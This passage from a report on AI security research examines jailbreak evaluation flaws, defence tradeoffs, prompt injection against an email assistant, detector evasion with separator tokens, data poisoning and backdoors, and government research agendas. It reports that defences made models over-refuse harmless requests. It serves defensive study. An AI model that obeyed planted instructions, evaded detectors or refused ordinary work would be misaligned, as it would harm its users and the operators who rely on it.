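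Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that an automated judge had made a large error for a trivial reason. They sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open models. The judge, a simple program, counted a reply as a successful attack unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. It recorded success rates of 16.8% on Llama 3 and 40.8% on the newer Llama 3.1, which made it look as if Meta had made its model much less safe.

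But the program's list of phrases used straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote "can't" with a curly one. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed failures were refusals. Removing those would lower its failure rate to 21.2%. When a language model judged the content of the replies, the two models' rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The second judge has problems too. It counted a reply as harmful even if the harmful content was incomplete and heavily qualified, which gave an overall success rate of 29.1%. Counting only usable harmful content gave 2.6%. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked this judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, so it also judged its own replies.

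For its browser test, Anthropic chose a judge that catches nearly every successful attack but raises some false alarms. This is the safer kind of error for a developer, but it could still distort a comparison if one model's harmless replies trigger more false alarms than another's. With agents, testers can often avoid the problem by checking the outcome directly, such as whether money left the simulated account.

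### Robustness at the expense of usefulness

In Niloy and Rahaman's test, the best defence was a self-reminder, which cut successful attacks from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. They did not measure how many harmless requests it also made the models refuse. Bayoumi and colleagues found that three layers of defence, one of them a self-reminder, more than tripled refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on a Llama model.

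Anthropic reports both how often Opus 4.5 refuses malicious coding requests and how often it succeeds on harmless and dual-use ones. Adding two instructions raised the refusal rate from 77.8% to 97.35% and the success rate from 93.07% to 96.52%. A safeguard therefore need not make a model less useful, but evaluators can confirm that it hasn't only by measuring success on harmless and dual-use requests.

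An agent can also look robust because it is incompetent. If it obeys a planted instruction to transfer money but fills in the form wrongly, a test that checks whether the money moved will record a failed attack. A more capable version might obey the same instruction and complete the transfer. Testers should therefore record both whether the agent tried to carry out the attack and whether it succeeded.

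### Reused attacks

Once an attack set is public, developers can train on it or build filters around it, deliberately or because the attacks turn up in text collected from the web. The score then partly measures how familiar the attacks are. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks in another collection. It missed every attack when attackers adapted by adding only separator tokens.

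A fixed set of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, because testers can run the same attacks before and after the update and compare the results. To estimate resistance to a new attacker, testers need attacks that the developer has not seen.

### What a credible claim states

A claim that others can check and compare should state:

- the exact model version, its thinking setting, its tools, and which safeguards were on
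- the attacker's goal, and the types of attack that the claim leaves out
- what the attacker knew about the defence, and what they could see after each attempt
- who or what carried out the attacks, whether they could adapt, and their budget in attempts, money or hours of expert work
- where the attacks came from, and whether the developer could have trained on them
- the number of separate test cases and of runs per case, with upper and lower limits on the success rate
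- the share of cases broken after one attempt and after larger numbers, up to what a real attacker could afford
- how the testers decided that an attack had worked, and how often a human check disagreed
- the results for the same attacker without the defence, and for the previous version if the claim is about progress
- how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed, and how many harmless requests it refused
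- who paid for the test, and whether outsiders can repeat it
- the date, and which later changes to the system would require a new test

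## Proposed foundations for resilience by design

Even a credible test covers only one version of a system and the attackers who took part. Some later attacker will probably do better, so operators need resilience as well as robustness, meaning a way to limit the harm and restore service. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), Volume 2 of its Special Publication 800-160, assumes that a skilled attacker will get in and sets engineers four goals: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt.

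The company anticipates an attack on the email assistant by working out what the assistant could do if deceived, keeping clean copies of its memory and rehearsing a response. The assistant withstands an attack if it keeps sorting mail while a reference monitor stops it from sending any. The company recovers by finding out what the deceived assistant did, reversing what it can and restoring the memory from before the planted email arrived. The company then adapts the design, perhaps by removing the assistant's ability to write to new addresses, so that the same trick fails even when reworded.

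A less robust system can be more resilient if its failures are noticed sooner. Suppose assistant A falls for one malicious email in 100, assistant B falls for five, and each leaks 200 messages a day once deceived. Over 100 malicious emails, A leaks 6,000 messages if its owner takes 30 days to notice, while B leaks 1,000 if its owner notices within a day each time. But the first day's leak may include the only message that mattered. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can make leaked information secret again, so recovery helps confidentiality much less than integrity or availability.

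### What GARD left behind

DARPA had already tried to put robustness on a scientific basis through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme it announced in 2019. GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, build defences that work against broad classes of attack, and create a testbed for evaluating them. Its first manager, Hava Siegelmann, compared the intended defences to an immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better the next time.

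The testing tools are GARD's clearest legacy. By the end of 2021, GARD teams had released Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. Google contributed deliberately weak defences for researchers to practise on. The programme also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open library of attacks and defences that IBM had started. In 2024 DARPA was passing the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

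The programme never achieved the guarantee in its name. The best network on RobustBench still mislabels more than a quarter of small images when an attacker makes tiny changes to their pixels, the kind of attack researchers have studied longest.

### AI Forge

AI Forge began with a recommendation in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It has fifteen research challenges, five of them on adversarial robustness. The other ten concern interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does) and control (keeping its behavior in line with what its operators intend). The table restates the robustness questions from DARPA's report. The last column is an interpretation, since the report describes goals but no criteria for meeting them.

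| Challenge | Question | What a successful answer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | How can a model resist poisoning and backdoors when nobody can vouch for all its data? | A limit on how far a given amount of poison can change the model's behaviour, at each stage of training |
| Adaptive adversaries | How can defences stay effective against AI attackers that probe and learn? | Attacks become much more expensive for an attacker who revises them, and ordinary users still get their work done |
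| Groups of agents | How can a group cooperate safely when an attacker controls some members or messages? | The group completes its main task without catastrophe while a stated number of members work for the enemy |
| Continual learning | How can a system learn from live data without letting an attacker steer it? | It learns real changes quickly, limits slow poisoning, and can remove bad data without full retraining |
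| Benchmarking | Which measurements are good enough to support certification and deployment? | Different testers get similar results, and the results predict how systems fare against new attackers |

The list includes little on recovery, one of NIST's four goals. The main recovery measures are removing malicious data from a system that keeps learning and isolating subverted agents. A company restoring a compromised model would also need to know exactly which version was running and what had changed since the last good one. DARPA placed that problem in its "control" category, where the stated concern is mostly accidental errors and unintended changes.

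A revised list for the programme's second cycle gives recovery more prominence. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, lists two robustness challenges instead of five: "Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries" and "Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption". Neither heading mentions groups of agents or continual learning, though either challenge could include them.

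The funding is modest for such large aims. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, outlined several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and receiving $750,000 to $3 million or more. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million, with computing costs estimated separately, and let each university submit one proposal on one challenge. With fifteen challenges listed, several awards a year could easily leave some without a project.

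Projects should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Attackers will be able to read the code, so any defence the programme produces will have to satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle from the start.

Nobody can yet judge the programme by its results. By late August 2026, the first cycle had closed to applicants, and GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's programme page still listed no awards in late October.

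### Two other research agendas

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out the result. Many of its priorities for agents overlap with DARPA's, including defending against prompt injection, testing groups of cooperating agents by attacking them, and tracing actions to the agents that took them.

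The Singapore group also looks for resilience outside the AI system. In 2026 it made societal resilience a fourth main area of research because attempts to prevent harm were falling short. If a jailbroken model helps someone design a dangerous virus, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may still stop them from making it. Defences like this matter most for open models, which their developers can't withdraw. DARPA's robustness challenges aim to keep a military AI system working and offer little protection to people endangered by someone else's model.

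Casper and Mindermann also report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. This is a serious objection to relying on research alone. Least privilege dates from 1975, so a company needs no new research to deny its email assistant access to the payroll. DARPA can reply that its customers have an unusual need, because military users want agents to act faster than people can supervise, while existing methods often protect an agent by restricting it or asking a person to approve its actions.

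At the National Science Foundation's request, the National Academies held a meeting in April 2026 that raised questions more than it set priorities. Its programme, *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026), had sessions on threat modelling, agents, evaluation and how far older security principles carry over to AI, but none on continual learning. D'Amico (2026) reported in *Securing AI Systems* that an issue paper would set out the research priorities. In August, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* still described that paper as in progress.

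The forum that held the meeting defines resilience to include a capacity for innovation as well as resistance and recovery. That is reasonable to want from a country's computer systems, but a wider definition makes it harder to say that a system has failed to meet it.

### Can anyone test a claim of security?

Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot raised this problem for computer security as a whole in *SoK: Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). They argue that the field relies too much on claims that no evidence could refute and too rarely checks its theories against practice.

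Suppose a standard states that no agent is secure without a certain filter. If attackers hijack an agent that lacks the filter, the claim seems right. If another agent runs without it for ten years and nothing happens, that doesn't refute the claim, because the attack may come tomorrow. Herley pointed out in 2016 that safeguards therefore accumulate, since new attacks can always justify adding one but no evidence can justify removing one. Evidence could, however, refute a claim that companies with the filter lose less money each year than similar companies without it.

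Their other main argument is that a proof establishes something about a mathematical model, and only observation can show whether a real system matches that model. A few months after the paper appeared, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had proved that the protocol's exchange of messages keeps its encryption key secret. The proof was correct, but it did not cover the moment when a device starts using the key. An attacker could make a device install the same key twice and then decrypt some of its traffic without learning the key.

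Proofs are still useful. The WPA2 proof ruled out a whole class of attacks, and engineers repaired the flaw without replacing the protocol. Designers should publish a proof's assumptions next to the theorem and pay people to attack those assumptions.

### Which challenges make a testable claim

As written, DARPA's five questions give no success threshold, attacker budget or definition of catastrophe. They are meant for researchers, who can put numbers in their own proposals, but some of the questions are much easier to turn into testable claims than others.

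Benchmarking is the easiest of these foundations to test. Testers could score twenty systems, give each one to a new team of attackers for forty hours, and see whether the systems with better scores held out longer. If the scores predicted this no better than chance, the benchmark would have failed. A new team is essential because new attacks did far better than existing ones in the US government's own agent test. GARD's record also suggests that benchmarking is the area where a government programme is most likely to produce something of lasting use.

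The challenge on training data contains one good candidate, a verifiable limit on the influence of suspect data. Finding a set of poisoned documents whose influence exceeds the limit would refute it. Classifiers can already be given such a limit by training separate models on different parts of the data and having them vote, but nobody has a practical equivalent for large language models. The challenge also includes developing tests that reveal backdoors even when nobody can find the poisoned data. Researchers can try such tests on backdoors they planted themselves, but a clean result on a real model would be only weak evidence that it has no backdoor of an unfamiliar kind.

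The stated goal for adaptive adversaries is to increase the resources an attacker needs while preserving performance. Even a 1% increase would count, so proposers have to specify how large an increase they promise and against whom. According to the programme of the April meeting, Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. This supports DARPA's view that fixed defences are not enough. However, the theorem also applies to a defence that keeps adding guardrails, because it has only finitely many at any moment. Revising the guardrails can still make the next successful prompt harder to find, so the resources an attacker needs are the right thing to measure.

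### Agents that cannot cause a catastrophe

The boldest aim in DARPA's report is to build groups of agents that are "architecturally incapable" of causing a catastrophe, however cleverly an attacker manipulates them. This aim allows for attackers deceiving the agents, so engineers can sometimes achieve it without making the agents harder to fool.

Suppose a group of agents runs a waterworks that treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4 milligrams per litre, or 4 kilograms an hour at that flow. If the chlorine pump is too small to deliver more than that, no planted message can make the agents exceed the limit, even if it deceives all of them, so this guarantee doesn't require proving anything about the language models.

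Then an attacker persuades the agent in charge of the valves to cut the flow to 100 cubic metres an hour. The same pump now delivers 40 milligrams of chlorine per litre, ten times the limit, although no agent has done anything forbidden. The safety argument was valid only for a waterworks with a constant flow, an example of the gap between model and world that Herley and van Oorschot describe. The engineers could close this gap by letting the flowing water drive the pump, so that less water means less chlorine, but they would have to anticipate that the flow could change.

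An attacker can exploit the mechanism for isolating subverted agents. If one accusation is enough to exclude an agent, a single subverted agent can get all the honest ones removed. If up to f agents may be subverted, the group should require accusations from at least f + 1 agents, so that at least one accuser is honest. An honest agent could still be wrongly removed, because the honest accuser may have believed a forged log.

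The best argument against this aim is that some systems exist to do dangerous things. A group of agents that selects targets must be able to cause an attack, and a false report may direct that attack at a hospital. Removing the ability would defeat the system's purpose, and requiring a person's approval would sacrifice some of the speed that DARPA wants. The aim is realistic where engineers can list the catastrophic outcomes and make them physically impossible, but it comes close to contradicting the purpose of agents that control weapons.

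### Whether learning is worth the risk

DARPA decided before the research began that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, so researchers must solve the security problems. The best argument for this position is that a system that never learns is a fixed target. The 2004 spam filter missed every spam message once the spammer had adapted, and a military opponent has more at stake than a spammer. DARPA thinks periodic retraining is often too slow.

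The choice between retraining and continual learning depends largely on how long retraining takes. Suppose an enemy changes its jamming twelve times a year, and after each change an army loses one drone a day until the drones' navigation model adapts. If retraining and checking the model take 30 days, the army loses 360 drones a year. Suppose a continually learning model would adapt at once and avoid those losses, but would have a 10% chance each year of a poisoning attack that destroys 1,000 drones, or 100 a year on average. Continual learning is then clearly better. But if the army could cut the retraining delay to five days, it would lose only 60 drones a year, and retraining would be the better choice.

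DARPA's report does not estimate either side of this comparison. The 10% would not stay fixed, because an enemy who discovers that the drones learn in flight has a new reason to feed them false data. The position may well be right for jamming, where conditions change by the hour and a mistake means losing a drone. It is much harder to defend for a system that helps to identify targets, where learning from false data even once could kill many people and a few days' delay might be tolerable.

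The challenge also sets a goal that goes further than the position, which is to let systems adapt "without inheriting new vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this is impossible for a system that learns from data it cannot verify, because an exact forgery would change the model's behaviour in the same way as the real data. Checking where the data came from helps when the source is a friendly sensor, but the enemy produces the jamming signals that the drones have to learn from. The army could limit how much such signals can change the model in a day, which would contain the damage from a forgery but also slow the drones' response to real jamming.
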